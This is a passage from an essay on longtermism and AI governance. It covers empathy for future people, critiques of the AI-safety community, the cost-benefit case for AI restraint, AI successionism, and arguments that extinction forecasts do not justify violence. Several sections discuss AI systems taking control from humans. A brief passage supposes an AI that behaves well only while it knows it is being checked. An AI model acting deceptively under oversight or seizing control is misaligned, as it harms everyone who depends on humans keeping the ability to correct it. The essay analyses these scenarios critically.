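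Longtermists should worry that the two attitudes were closely associated in a sample of moral philosophers. The association is unsurprising because philosophers try to hold consistent views and utilitarianism implies both attitudes. But philosophers developed longtermism, and people who study it closely may come to connect attitudes that the public keeps apart. Alternatively, people who already hold both attitudes may be more likely to study moral philosophy. Researchers could test these explanations by giving students the scale before and after a course on utilitarianism.

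Agreeing with a statement about torture is very different from torturing someone. A philosopher may accept that killing would be right in an imaginary case and still be as reluctant as anyone else to hurt a real person.

### Less feeling for people in the future

Most people seem to give future people too little weight, whereas critics worry that longtermists give them too much. Coleman and DeSteno, in *Intertemporal Empathy Decline*, report four experiments with 4,698 people in total. In the first, participants read about a woman who breaks her ankle while jogging, either in the present or 25 years from now. They felt about a quarter of a standard deviation less distress when the accident was in the future.

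Participants expected Mary to suffer only slightly less in the future, and the difference was not statistically significant in either this experiment or a second one about a woman with breathing trouble. Coleman and DeSteno conclude that people expect the same pain but care less about it. However, the estimates were lower by a similar amount both times, so people may also expect slightly less pain, though this difference was smaller than the difference in distress.

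In the second experiment, participants also said whether they would rather treat three people with a respiratory disease now or 300 people in 50 years. On average, they leaned towards treating the three now. Some may have reasoned that doctors would have a cure by then, or that money set aside for so long might never reach a patient. These are good reasons to prefer the present, but they would have to be very strong to outweigh treating a hundred times as many patients.

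The effect on donations was small. In the third experiment, people could give part of $20 to a charity that reduces air pollution. They gave an average of $10.50 when told it would help people living now, and $9.89 when told it would help people living 200 years from now.

In the last experiment, some participants spent 30 seconds imagining the face of a person suffering 200 years from now and the sounds she would make. They then felt about as much empathy as participants who had read about a present sufferer. This suggests that much of the gap in empathy between present and future sufferers comes from a failure to imagine the future ones. If people care as much after 30 seconds of imagining, their earlier indifference was probably not a considered view about what they owe to the future.

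So longtermists have some evidence that their arithmetic corrects a bias. But correcting a bias that reduces a donation by 61 cents does not justify giving future people almost all the weight in a decision. No one can picture 10¹⁶ people, and a person who relies on numbers that large has set aside the feelings that lead her to undervalue future people. Those feelings might also have stopped her from harming someone in front of her.

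The same bias may affect how people judge longtermists. Law and colleagues cite experiments in which participants rated people who helped larger numbers in the far future as less moral and less trustworthy than people who helped fewer people nearer the present. Participants also chose the far-future helpers less often as partners in economic games. Some of the hostility to longtermism may therefore reflect a general preference for people who look after those around them. We have reason to want friends who would put us ahead of strangers, but that preference is poor evidence that longtermists judge badly.

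### Expecting paradise or collapse

Torres's claim that visions of utopia lead to violence needs different evidence, since people can care about the future without expecting it to be wonderful. Syropoulos and colleagues found that longtermists thought about ideal societies somewhat more than others did. They also cite earlier research in which people who thought about ideal societies were more engaged with society and more in favour of improving it. This doesn't refute Torres, because a housing campaigner and a bomber may both be trying to bring about an ideal society, but it suggests that utopian thinking leads to campaigning more often than to violence.

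Surveys of Americans who expect a civil war offer some evidence about belief in a coming catastrophe. *Expectations of and perceived need for civil war in the USA* reports a 2023 survey of 9,385 people, of whom 5.7 percent agreed strongly or very strongly that there would be a civil war in the next few years. In that group, 38 percent also agreed that the country needs one "to set things right". By my calculation from the published percentages, fewer than 2 percent of the other respondents did.

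*Public opinion on civil war in the USA as of mid-2024* found that expecting a civil war and believing the country needs one were both more common in groups that were more willing to use political violence. But the survey doesn't show whether expecting a war makes people want one. Someone who already hates his opponents may expect a war because he would welcome it. And most people who expected a war did not say the country needed one.

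The QAnon conspiracy theory combines catastrophe and utopia more directly. Its followers believe a coming "storm" will sweep away corrupt elites and restore the rightful leaders. *Party affiliation, political ideology, views on democracy and society*, another American survey on political violence, measured support for QAnon by asking about both the storm and whether Satan-worshipping paedophiles control the country's institutions. If QAnon supporters turned out to be more violent, it would be hard to say how much was due to hope for the storm and how much to hatred of the supposed paedophiles.

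History suggests that expecting the end of the world is not enough to make people violent. In 1844, tens of thousands of Americans known as Millerites expected Christ to return on 22 October. When he didn't, most went home disappointed. In 1995, the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo, which also expected the end of the world, released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway and killed more than a dozen people. Its leader had taught that killing people could benefit them spiritually. The Millerites had no such teaching and were waiting for God to act. Violence may therefore depend more on whether believers think they are permitted to kill and have a part in bringing about the new world. The same two questions apply to violence by anyone who fears a catastrophe, including attacks on AI executives.

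### The people who make the decisions

Nearly all the evidence on longtermist attitudes comes from Americans who described their own attitudes online for a few dollars. Their answers usually had no consequences, and even in the donation experiment, the researchers carried out only five people's choices. Syropoulos and colleagues acknowledge that the people they call longtermists may differ from members of the movement, most of whom have spent far more time considering the arguments than the 12 minutes the survey took.

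The distortion objection matters most for people with money or power, such as large donors and government advisers. They may differ from survey participants in ambition and confidence, and they often benefit personally from the conclusions they reach. Bankman-Fried would probably have scored high on a questionnaire about concern for humanity, but a survey of the public can't show how someone like him reasons when his company is about to fail and a good argument would let him keep going.

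A better test would use a case like Häggström's, in which a president considers attacking a country to stop a possible threat to humanity. Researchers could tell half the participants that eight billion lives are at stake and the other half that 10¹⁶ are, then ask how likely the threat would have to be before they approved the attack. Accepting a lower probability when more lives are at stake would not by itself show distortion, because some moral theories recommend it. But researchers could also give everyone the same weak intelligence report and ask how reliable it is. The number of lives at stake has no bearing on the report's reliability, so if participants given the larger number rated the report as more reliable, the stakes would be distorting their judgement.

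## Does either side of the AI governance dispute depend on the far future?

In September 2026, several critics of the AI safety movement argued that a strange philosophy lies behind the calls to restrain AI. Another writer made almost the opposite accusation, that people with this philosophy are building AI and might let humanity die out for the sake of happy machines. Both accusations matter only if someone's case for restraining or building AI depends on the far future.

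The latest round of the dispute began on 8 September, when Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic. He said that neither Anthropic nor his previous employer, OpenAI, was acting responsibly. Franzen (2026) reports in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), then put the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade at more than 10 percent. Franzen adds that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay days later asking companies and countries to cooperate in pacing the development of AI and to let in more outside observers.

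### Warnings from an odd subculture

Many of the people giving these warnings belong to the overlapping communities of effective altruists, longtermists and "rationalists", an online movement devoted to clearer thinking. In Talking Points Memo's *We Need to Talk about AI, the ‘Rationalists’ and ‘Longtermism’*, the political journalist Josh Marshall calls the popular versions of their ideas absurd. It gives him pause that so many people who fear AI come from that world, including Coxon, who spent his formative years among London rationalists. But Marshall says he has no expertise in AI, and he warns readers not to conclude that AI is safe just because these ideas are absurd.

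David Karpf, who studies technology and politics, is harsher. In *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, Karpf (2026) compares rationalism in Silicon Valley to Scientology in Hollywood. He accepts that Coxon and Hubinger believe what they say, but he thinks a closed community has talked itself into extreme conclusions. He criticises rationalists without mentioning longtermism. He also wants to slow the industry down, because he expects it to make many things worse in the rush for superintelligence and thinks the American government needs time to rebuild its ability to regulate.

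The far future is central to Torres's (2026) account of AI safety. *AI Safety, Explained* traces the field to people who hoped that humanity would become a new "posthuman" species, settle the universe and run vast numbers of simulated minds on computers. They needed superintelligence to get there, but realised it might destroy everyone first. In 2000, the computer scientist Bill Joy proposed giving up whole fields of dangerous technology. Torres says that Bostrom and Yudkowsky could not accept this because it would also have meant giving up the utopia, so they set out to make superintelligence safe instead.

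Torres concludes that "alignment" just means that a superintelligence brings about this utopia. That doesn't follow, even if the history is right. An engineer who stops an AI agent from breaking into another company's computers is working on alignment and may never have thought about other galaxies. Torres's history also makes longtermism a poor explanation for wanting to ban superintelligence permanently. Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe includes humanity never fulfilling its potential, so people who hope for a posthuman civilisation have a strong reason to build the technology eventually.

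Readers can still fairly ask how much weight to give warnings from a single community. Suppose you thought there was a 5 percent chance that AI would kill everyone, and a hundred researchers then told you that the danger was serious. If you learned that they would have said so whatever the evidence, you would have reason to disregard their warnings and go back to 5 percent, but not to go lower. With 8.2 billion people now alive, a 5 percent chance of everyone dying amounts to 410 million expected deaths.

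In Talking Points Memo's *Who Is Behind the AI/Existential Risk Scare?*, Marshall also observes that the community's members are everywhere among the people developing AI as well as among those warning about it. So we can infer little about which policy someone supports from their membership.

Trust matters more when outsiders can't check a claim. Coxon says that executives who sound measured in public admit in private that they are afraid, and we have to decide whether to believe him. But anyone with access to the records can investigate whether an AI system attacked another company. Karpf's doubts about the community are a reason to rely on evidence that people can check.

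The evidence is mixed on Karpf's further claim that rationalists naturally oppose government regulation. TechCentral.ie's *So, we're back to 'AI killing us all'* quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, saying that international coordination on AI should be a top priority for governments. But it also reports that Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, had recently joined other technology bosses at a meeting where American officials urged other countries to leave AI alone. Karpf has good reason to distrust these companies' promises, whatever their employees think about the far future.

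### Who would be harmed?

The recent warnings are about people who are alive now. Coxon says that those building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and his former colleague Samuel Marks says that extinction could come within the next few years. If Hubinger's 10 percent is right, the expected loss is

8.2 × 10⁹ × 0.1 = 820 million lives,

without counting anyone born later. That is nearly 14 years' worth of deaths from all causes worldwide. The danger in Amodei's essay that Franzen picks out is even closer. Amodei thought that AI could potentially take over the entire internet within six to twelve months.

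In a similar appeal earlier, in 2023, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement, signed by hundreds of researchers and executives, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". People can want to prevent a pandemic without holding any theory about future generations.

Legislators have written AI laws that cover harms far smaller than extinction. California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve an advanced AI model behaving in certain ways, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. The RAISE Act, which New York's legislature passed in June 2025, defined "critical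 harm" similarly, with a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The governor later negotiated amendments that brought the law closer to California's.

Neither threshold depends on future generations. California's penalties would also make little sense to someone counting 10¹⁶ future lives, because the maximum fine is $1 million per violation, a trivial sum for a large AI company.

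Zeteo's *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* attacks a draft federal bill, backed by Anthropic, that also uses thresholds of 50 casualties and $1 billion. Zeteo takes this to mean that Anthropic would let a model kill or badly hurt up to 50 people in a single incident. That is unfair, because a threshold for special regulation doesn't make smaller harms legal, just as a law on major industrial accidents doesn't permit a factory to kill one worker. But it is reasonable to ask why a model should have to endanger dozens of people before regulators can block it. That objection comes from caring more about small numbers of people alive today, which is the opposite of longtermism.

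Public statements may not reveal why people support a policy. A longtermist might talk about the next few years because voters care about them, much as MacAskill expected a moderate version of longtermism to have wider appeal. So the laws show that someone without longtermist motives can accept the reasons given for them, but not that their supporters have no such motives.

*Why They Disagree* (December 2025) examined conversations about AI on Lex Fridman's podcast to find the source of the dispute. The researchers used several language models to divide the speakers' arguments into definitions, factual claims, causal claims and moral premises. They found that speakers disagreed about extinction mainly because they made different causal claims, especially about whether designers can control what emerges from a complex system, and found no significant disagreement about moral values. The guests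 on one podcast are not a representative sample, and a language model could miss a moral assumption that a speaker never states. But if the dispute were mostly about how much future people matter, we would expect some guests to say so.

### Are eight billion people enough?

The most detailed case that they are comes from Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism*. Shulman and Thornley ask what the United States should spend if it applies the cost-benefit analysis it already uses for road safety and pollution. They argue that a set of measures against engineered pandemics, nuclear war and dangerous AI would cost less than $400 billion and could lower the risk of existential catastrophe over a decade by at least a tenth of a percentage point.

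With about 330 million Americans, a cut of that size saves 330,000 of them in expectation. The cost per life is

$400 billion / 330,000 = about $1.2 million,

well below the $10 million or so that American agencies will typically pay. The programme would therefore be a bargain even if nobody counted foreigners or future generations. The weak point is the estimate of a tenth of a percentage point, since nobody has measured how much any policy reduces the risk of extinction. The programme would still pass if the true figure were an eighth as large, but not if it were a hundredth.

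Shulman and Thornley also think that longtermists should recommend this approach to governments. A democratic government that followed strong longtermism would have to impose heavy burdens on its citizens for the sake of future people, who can't vote, and the citizens would probably refuse. With cost-benefit analysis, the government would only be applying a standard that citizens already accept. Longtermists could then ask for a little more, up to what citizens are willing to pay to benefit later generations.

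Philosophers have also defended a duty to prevent extinction without appealing to the happiness of future people. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns argues in *What's Wrong with Human Extinction?* (2017) that people who never exist have no complaint against us, but that living people can object to dying early and to the distress of knowing that everything they care about is about to end. Patrick Kaczmarek and Simon Beard base the duty on the sacrifices of earlier generations, who gave up their comfort and sometimes their lives for posterity. They think we would wrong those generations by making their sacrifices futile, even if everyone alive agreed to let humanity die out.

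The argument about earlier generations would be hard to turn into a budget, because it is unclear how much we owe the dead. Finneron-Burns's argument is much more useful for the dispute about AI, because none of the eight billion people at risk has agreed to die.

Even opponents of longtermism often want to restrain AI. Current Affairs published Torres's attack on longtermism in 2021 and has since published *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn't Exist*. The article objects to giving private companies so much power to shape the future, and its case rests on many kinds of catastrophic harm, whether or not AI leads to extinction. Franzen doesn't expect extinction and worries more about people using AI to oppress and kill other people.

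Leaving out the far future does change some priorities. Shulman and Thornley give the example of large shelters whose few survivors could rebuild civilisation after a disaster. A shelter for 10,000 people saves at most 10,000 people alive today, so it may fail a cost-benefit test, but it could be worth almost any price to someone who counts 10¹⁶ descendants. If those descendants aren't counted, an AI disaster that kills 99 percent of people is also nearly as bad as one that kills everyone, and governments have little reason to prefer a policy that prevents only extinction.

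### What is a year of delay worth?

The far future makes the biggest difference to how long people should be willing to wait for advanced AI. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom argued that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years, because galaxies last for billions of years. A civilisation that could flourish for a billion years would lose 1 percent of its future to a ten-million-year delay, and a one-point increase in its chance of having any future would make up for that.

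Someone who counts only living people should be much less patient if she expects AI to cure diseases and ageing. About 60 million people die every year. Suppose that a safe superintelligence would put an end to all these deaths as soon as it arrived. A year's delay would then cost

60 million / 8.2 billion = 0.73 percent

of the people now alive, so it would have to cut the risk of extinction by about 0.7 percentage points to be worthwhile. (The exact figure is lower if the danger is great, because waiting costs nothing in cases where AI would have killed everyone anyway. If the risk is 50 percent, a cut of about 0.4 points is enough.)

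| Who counts, and what safe AI would do | Cut in extinction risk needed to justify a year's delay |
|---|---|
| Everyone in Bostrom's vast future | One ten-millionth of a percentage point |
| Living people, if AI would prevent all deaths | About 0.7 percentage points |
| Living people, if AI would prevent one death in ten | About 0.07 percentage points |
| Living people, if AI would save no lives | Any cut at all |

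About 600 million people would die during a ten-year pause. If AI would prevent all deaths, the pause is just worth it for people now alive when it reduces the risk from 10 percent to 2 percent. If it only reduces the risk to 5 percent, it causes more deaths than it prevents. A fifty-year pause would not be worth it for them even if it removed the risk completely, because about three billion people would die in that time. Someone who accepts Bostrom's 2003 argument would consider fifty years a trivial delay in exchange for removing the risk.

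Bostrom has now worked through the question from the side of the living. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he sets future generations aside and compares developing superintelligence to having risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country, he estimates that they could expect to live for about 1,400 years. With a probability *p* that it kills everyone instead, building it gives people more years in expectation than never building it as long as

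(1 − *p*) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any *p* below about 97 percent.

This threshold applies to a choice between building superintelligence now and never building it, so it doesn't imply that we should hurry when waiting would make the technology safer. When the choice is how long to wait, the 1,400 years largely cancel out, because they determine the size of both the loss to people who die during the wait and the gain from a better chance of survival. In Bostrom's models, the best policy is often to move quickly until the technology is nearly ready and then pause briefly before using it fully. He also warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good.

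Bostrom's surgery analogy leaves out consent. A surgeon may offer a patient an operation with a high risk of death, but she may not operate on eight billion people because she thinks it would be good for them on average. Many of them would refuse. Almost no healthy 30-year-old would accept a 5 percent chance of living for 1,400 years and a 95 percent chance of dying tonight, even though the offer gives her 70 years in expectation. Bostrom does consider people for whom extra years matter less and less, and still finds that high risks are often worth taking.

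The analogy also assumes that superintelligence would bring extraordinary medical advances. People who doubt that AI will become powerful enough to kill everyone should usually also doubt that it will abolish death, so they can't use Bostrom's figures to argue for speed. Those who accept both forecasts face a conflict between the interests of patients who will die soon without new treatments and those of everyone AI would put at risk.

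The interests of people alive today are enough to justify safety tests, or a pause of a few years that makes AI substantially safer. But waiting centuries for a technology that would save everyone now alive can be justified only by counting future people. If critics persuade longtermists to stop counting future people, some of those longtermists may become more eager to build superintelligence.

### The utility monster at work

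Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, fears extinction from AI and organised the 2023 statement. In AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), he argues that some people inside the AI companies are dangerous because they are utilitarians. Utilitarians count the well-being of every sentient being impartially. If AIs become sentient and can turn electricity into happiness more efficiently than people can, total well-being might be greatest if AIs got all the resources and people none. Philosophers call such a being a utility monster.

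Hendrycks is right that a strict believer in the total view should replace humanity if that produces more well-being overall. Bostrom's definition of existential risk also refers to intelligent life that began on Earth, so a universe full of flourishing AIs might not count as an existential catastrophe even if every human had died. People who hear researchers promise to reduce existential risk may reasonably assume they mean keeping humans alive.

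However, impartiality alone doesn't justify replacing humans with AIs. Someone with a person-affecting view could give an AI's pain the same weight as a child's and still see no reason to create billions of happy AIs. Hendrycks's conclusion also requires that it be permissible to kill people, or at least let them die, for the greater good. His argument is therefore a new case of the licence objection, and it applies to the same strict consequentialists as Häggström's example of the president.

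One of Hendrycks's main examples is *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, in which Shulman and Bostrom discuss a compromise that gives very happy AIs 99.99 percent of all resources and people 0.01 percent. They suggest this split because it would give both sides nearly everything they want. Hendrycks says it would leave humanity in a terrarium, but Shulman and Bostrom are talking about the resources of space, and 0.01 percent of the Milky Way's hundred billion stars is ten million stars. His stronger objection is that nobody can control the outcome so precisely. People who owned ten million stars would still depend on much more powerful beings to respect their property.

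Hendrycks has weaker evidence about the companies. He cites the researcher Andrew Critch's estimate that about 10 percent of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they think AI will be morally superior. This is one person's impression, and someone can believe that AI will be morally superior without being a utilitarian. Hendrycks also lists personal ties. Dario Amodei once shared a house with Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. The philosopher Amanda Askell, who works on the character of Anthropic's models, was married to MacAskill. These ties show that effective altruists have influence at Anthropic, but not what anyone there would sacrifice for happy machines. Karnofsky has publicly warned against maximising any single thing.

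Hendrycks concedes that perhaps none of the people he names would endorse extinction, but he worries about what they might do in a dilemma. In his example, the public votes to limit the power of AIs and keep humans in charge. Utilitarians at an AI company believe that the AIs would govern better and have far happier lives, so they are tempted to release systems that can take control, although this might eventually lead to extinction.

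A strict utilitarian could be tempted even if she doubted that AIs have feelings. Suppose she thinks a universe of happy AIs would be worth a million times as much as a future run by humans. If there is a chance *q* that the AIs really are happy, and otherwise their lives have no value, then handing over the future has the higher expected value when

*q* × 1,000,000 > 1,

or whenever *q* is above one in a million. This is the problem of tiny probabilities again, with the danger now coming from the people who do the sum.

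In *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's*, a discussion on an effective altruism forum, one commenter answers that utilitarians can want humans to stay in control because AIs may have no well-being, or may suffer. The calculation shows that the first possibility is not enough to justify this preference. The second matters much more, because if the AIs are as likely to be miserable as happy, and to the same degree, filling the universe with them has zero expected value. But the utilitarian case for humanity's survival then depends on a guess about what it is like to be a machine.

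Another commenter points out that a misaligned AI would pursue arbitrary goals rather than maximise anyone's well-being, so even people who want AIs to inherit the universe must first learn to control what AIs want. Someone replies that a misaligned AI might happen to pursue its own well-being very effectively. That is possible, but a utilitarian has no reason to risk the whole future on that chance when she could wait. Bostrom used utilitarianism, the theory Hendrycks fears, to conclude in 2003 that ten million years of delay would be worth accepting for one percentage point of safety. Hendrycks's worry is therefore more convincing as an account of what utilitarians might do once they thought they could build AIs with good lives than as an explanation of why companies are racing.

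Hendrycks cites some people who favour handing control to AIs. The philosopher Matthew Adelstein argues that we should give control to "philosophically reflective AIs" because they are more likely than we are to answer moral questions correctly. Hendrycks also quotes Tom Davidson, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, who wrote that a human takeover might be worse than an AI takeover. Someone could agree with Davidson and still vote to keep AIs out of power because, as Hendrycks acknowledges, Davidson was comparing AI control with rule by one person, not with democracy.

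Hendrycks recommends replacing utilitarianism with Eigenism, the theory that we should care about others in proportion to how closely we are connected with them. This protects humanity from being replaced by AIs with little connection to us. But a forum commenter asks whether it also permits people to favour their own sex or race, and says that the paper setting out the theory gives a family dog about 75 percent of the moral weight of all strangers from different cultures combined. Another objects that Hendrycks rejects impartiality because its conclusions are unwelcome, as they would also have been to slave owners. The comparison is imperfect, because freed slaves were better off, whereas the replaced humans would be dead.

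Hendrycks also suggests that the American government should eventually block the influence of utilitarian "insider threats" in AI companies. They would be very hard to identify, since almost everyone believes that consequences matter to some extent. A company could instead require several people to approve the release of any powerful system, and record who has access to it. These rules would stop a utilitarian from acting alone, and would work equally well against a thief or a spy.

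### People who would welcome a successor

Some people say openly that AI should inherit the world. *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* (Torres, 2026) cites the Vox journalist Sigal Samuel, who defines AI successionists as people who think that AI is our rightful heir and that we should hand the world over to it, even if we go extinct. Torres finds the term misleading because most members of the movement Torres criticises hope instead to become posthuman themselves, perhaps by uploading their minds to computers. The difference between turning into a machine and dying to make room for one matters to someone who wants to survive, though both could end the human species as it exists now.

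Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award, has said that we should not resist succession by AI. When asked about human extinction, he said it would be OK if we were really holding the universe back from being the best it could be. According to Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024), Google's co-founder Larry Page reportedly dismissed efforts to prevent extinction by AI as "speciesist" and "sentimental nonsense". On 5 October 2026, Elon Musk called spreading superintelligence to the stars a great success for a "biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to a larger one. Musk didn't say in that sentence what should happen to humans afterwards, but *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) reports that many readers thought he was talking about replacing humanity.

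Guillaume Verdon, a founder of the effective accelerationism movement, thinks that people who want more intelligence in the universe should not stay attached to the human form. He has also urged people to follow the "will of the universe". This is very different from Sidgwick's "point of view of the universe" because it leaves out concern for how well anyone's life goes. Intelligence and energy use can increase while everyone suffers, so even a utilitarian has reason to object.

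Sutton also argues that succession is inevitable. If it is, we should prepare for it, but that wouldn't make it good, just as the fact that everyone dies doesn't make murder good.

An accelerationist who writes as Lumpenspace sounds more modest. In the 2026 debate *AI Superseding Humanity is a GOOD Thing?!*, he puts the chance that superintelligence supersedes humanity at 30 percent and says he is fine with that. The host, Liron Shapira, asks whether he would see value in a universe covered with tiny paperclips, the standard example of a pointless goal. He says of course not, but adds that this won't happen because a superintelligence would find it boring. So his acceptance of succession depends on a forecast about what AIs will want. If the forecast is wrong, he has reason, by his own values, to join the people trying to slow AI down.

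Among the builders, these people's case depends most clearly on the far future or the whole universe. Critch guesses that about 5 percent of AI professionals would accept human extinction because AIs will be fitter to survive. Even if he is right, most people in the industry need some other reason to build AI. The AI researcher David Krueger listed several in testimony to a Canadian parliamentary committee, published by openparliament.ca. He said some people want humanity replaced, but he also mentioned the desire to make a lot of money and the belief that somebody else will build AI if they don't.

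Anthropic gives a version of that last reason. According to Mint's *Anthropic's warnings of a possible AI doom scenario are out of whack*, the company has said that slowing down would be good but could leave everyone less safe if the least cautious developers caught up. Mint's columnist replies that Anthropic hasn't explained why an explosive growth in AI's abilities would be safer if it started at Anthropic. That is a good objection, and it would be just as good if humanity were certain to end in a hundred years. Anthropic is also preparing to sell shares to the public at a possible valuation of $2 trillion, which gives it an ordinary financial reason to keep building.

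### Arguing about the forecast

An Economist editorial in Hindustan Times, *Effective altruism is this century's biggest idea*, complains that critics who want to speed AI up to beat China find it easier to attack effective altruists than to answer their arguments. It credits effective altruists with predicting rapid progress in AI, and says that many recent accidents resemble scenarios from their blogs. But it shares some of the critics' fears. It warns that people who claim to act for trillions of future lives may end up justifying atrocities, and expresses alarm that many effective altruists in Silicon Valley trust only themselves with AI.

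Critics of longtermism often echo Steven Pinker's account of utopian violence. In 2026, he debated the danger from AI with the blogger Scott Alexander. Pinker objects that people who predict doom treat intelligence as a single quantity that can grow until it reaches omniscience. He thinks that any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and that it can learn about the world only by observing and experimenting. Alexander answers in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that later models will be more intelligent still, and that at some point they will surpass people. He says his argument depends only on these claims.

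Alexander's reply answers the complaint about omniscience, since a system doesn't have to know everything to outwit us. It is less effective against Pinker's point about experiments, though that point counts more against some routes to disaster than others. A brilliant AI might still need years of trials to develop a drug, and perhaps a weapon. But some dangerous acts, such as breaking into computers, require little waiting, because the attacker finds out at once whether an attempt has worked. None of these arguments depends on how many people will live in the distant future.

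The businessman Amjad Masad, whose company uses Anthropic's models, makes a similar objection in Mint, predicting that bottlenecks will slow the growth of AI's abilities for years. Mint's columnist concludes that we should worry first about cybersecurity, privacy and people's ability to think for themselves. If Masad is right, even someone who cares about 10¹⁶ future lives has less reason to want an emergency pause, but a person who cares only about her own children has reason to want one if he is wrong.

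Matthew Barnett, a critic of heavy AI regulation, also argues from a forecast. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, he expects alignment to be fairly easy because judging a piece of work is usually easier than producing it. People could therefore check whether an AI slightly smarter than they are is behaving badly, correct it during training, and then use it to help align the next one. He also discusses how strongly societies will respond to AI by default, because one reason for heavy regulation now is the belief that they would otherwise do too little.

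Opponents can challenge the first step in this chain. A teacher can often recognise a correct proof that she couldn't have found, but an AI may behave well only while it knows someone is checking. If even one early AI in the chain did this, people would be relying on a dishonest assistant to inspect its successors. Researchers can test for this by giving AIs chances to cheat in situations that seem unobserved. The results should change Barnett's mind or his opponents' minds, whatever either side thinks about people who haven't been born.

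## Do predictions of extinction by AI justify violence or emergency powers?

Tests may eventually show whether some forecasts about AI are right, but people who already expect it to kill everyone have to decide what to do before then. Critics often tell them that anyone who really believed this would go further than signing petitions. In April 2026, after someone threw a firebomb at the home of OpenAI's chief executive, the political newsletter Dossier made this challenge especially sharply in *AI Doomers Built a Radical Ideology*. It accused people who warn of extinction of building an ideology with "no logical ceiling on justified action" and asked what they would do if persuasion failed and the companies carried on.

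### What the argument for violence needs

To get from the forecast to an attack, someone has to accept four premises:

- AI is likely enough to kill a vast number of people.
- Attacking the people who build it would make that less likely.
- No peaceful course of action would do as well.
- No moral constraint forbids the attack.

The argument that a forecast of extinction justifies violence doesn't depend on counting future generations. If an attacker kills one person and lowers the chance of human extinction by more than one in 8.2 billion, he saves more than one living person in expectation. If he also counts 10¹⁶ future lives, he needs a reduction of only one in ten quadrillion. Nobody could measure either reduction, so in practice a strict consequentialist faces the same problem whether or not he counts the far future.

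Because the required reduction is so small, the calculation depends almost entirely on whether an attack makes extinction more or less likely. There is little reason to expect an attack to help. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, nearly all the staff threatened to continue their work at Microsoft, and he returned within five days. An assassin would leave the researchers, computers and rival companies in place. He would also make it easier to dismiss everyone else who wants AI restrained, as Dossier's article shows.

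In *Why Terrorism Does Not Work* (2006), the political scientist Max Abrahms studied 28 groups that the American government had designated as terrorist organisations and found that they had achieved only 7 percent of their policy goals. Most of these groups were fighting governments over territory or power, so we can't infer from this figure exactly how attacks on a technology company would turn out. But a lone attacker has no obvious reason to expect better results.

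The premise about peaceful alternatives is also doubtful. California and New York have passed laws on advanced AI, and Amodei has asked his own industry to slow down. These steps may be too weak or too late, but even if every peaceful method failed, it wouldn't follow that violence would work.

A more careful defender of violence might say that the constraint against killing protects innocent people, and that someone who knowingly endangers everyone has lost some of that protection. Most people accept something similar about self-defence. You may shoot a man who is about to shoot a stranger if nothing less will stop him. But that shot saves the stranger, whereas killing an executive will probably save nobody. A firebomb also endangers everyone else in the house. Even a threshold deontologist, who thinks constraints may be broken when enough is at stake, has good reason to forbid an attack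 that will probably achieve nothing.

If sincere belief in enormous stakes were enough to justify killing, people who fear AI and people who long for it could both claim the right to kill each other. Someone who expects AI to cure nearly all disease could hold those campaigning for a pause responsible for millions of deaths, and claim to be justified in attacking them. In *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, who said that an investor had called for violence against him.

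### Abortion and nuclear weapons

People who believe that abortion is killing have faced the same challenge for decades. There are about a million abortions a year in the United States. Anyone who thinks each one kills a person believes that a slaughter is already happening, and that belief doesn't depend on a forecast. Yet when Scott Roeder murdered the abortion doctor George Tiller in a Kansas church in 2009, the main anti-abortion organisations condemned him.

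Opponents of abortion who reject violence may sincerely believe both that a fetus is a person and that private citizens may not execute people. This is at least as plausible as the cynical explanation that they don't really believe a fetus is a person. Most of us hold pairs of beliefs like this. For example, someone can be certain that a court has acquitted a murderer and still think it wrong for a private citizen to kill him.

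Paul Hill, who murdered a doctor and the doctor's escort in Florida in 1994, claimed that he was defending the unborn. Given his beliefs, he had a more direct case than anyone who attacks an AI executive to prevent extinction, because he could point to particular abortions that the doctor was about to perform. An executive isn't about to kill any particular person, and the predicted extinction might never happen.

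Opponents of abortion can't reject clinic violence on the grounds that violence never works. The economists Mireille Jacobson and Heather Royer studied attacks on American abortion providers between 1973 and 2003, and found that the attacks reduced abortion services in the areas affected. The overall effect was much smaller because women travelled elsewhere. AI companies could also move their work, which is a reason to expect attacks on them to fail. But most opponents of abortion would still object to clinic bombings after reading this study, so their objection doesn't rest only on the bombings being useless.

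Their peaceful campaign also achieved one of its main aims in 2022, when the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*, 49 years after deciding it. Someone who expects extinction within ten years can't wait that long. This is the most worrying difference between the cases, because a short deadline makes every peaceful method look too slow, even to someone with no evidence that violence would be faster.

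Nuclear weapons resemble AI more closely because they threaten everyone, including the people who control them. Bertrand Russell went to prison at 89 for protesting against them. In 1980, eight activists entered a General Electric plant in Pennsylvania, hammered on the nose cones of nuclear warheads and waited for the police. Whatever we think of the break-in, Russell and the activists took the danger seriously without trying to kill anyone.

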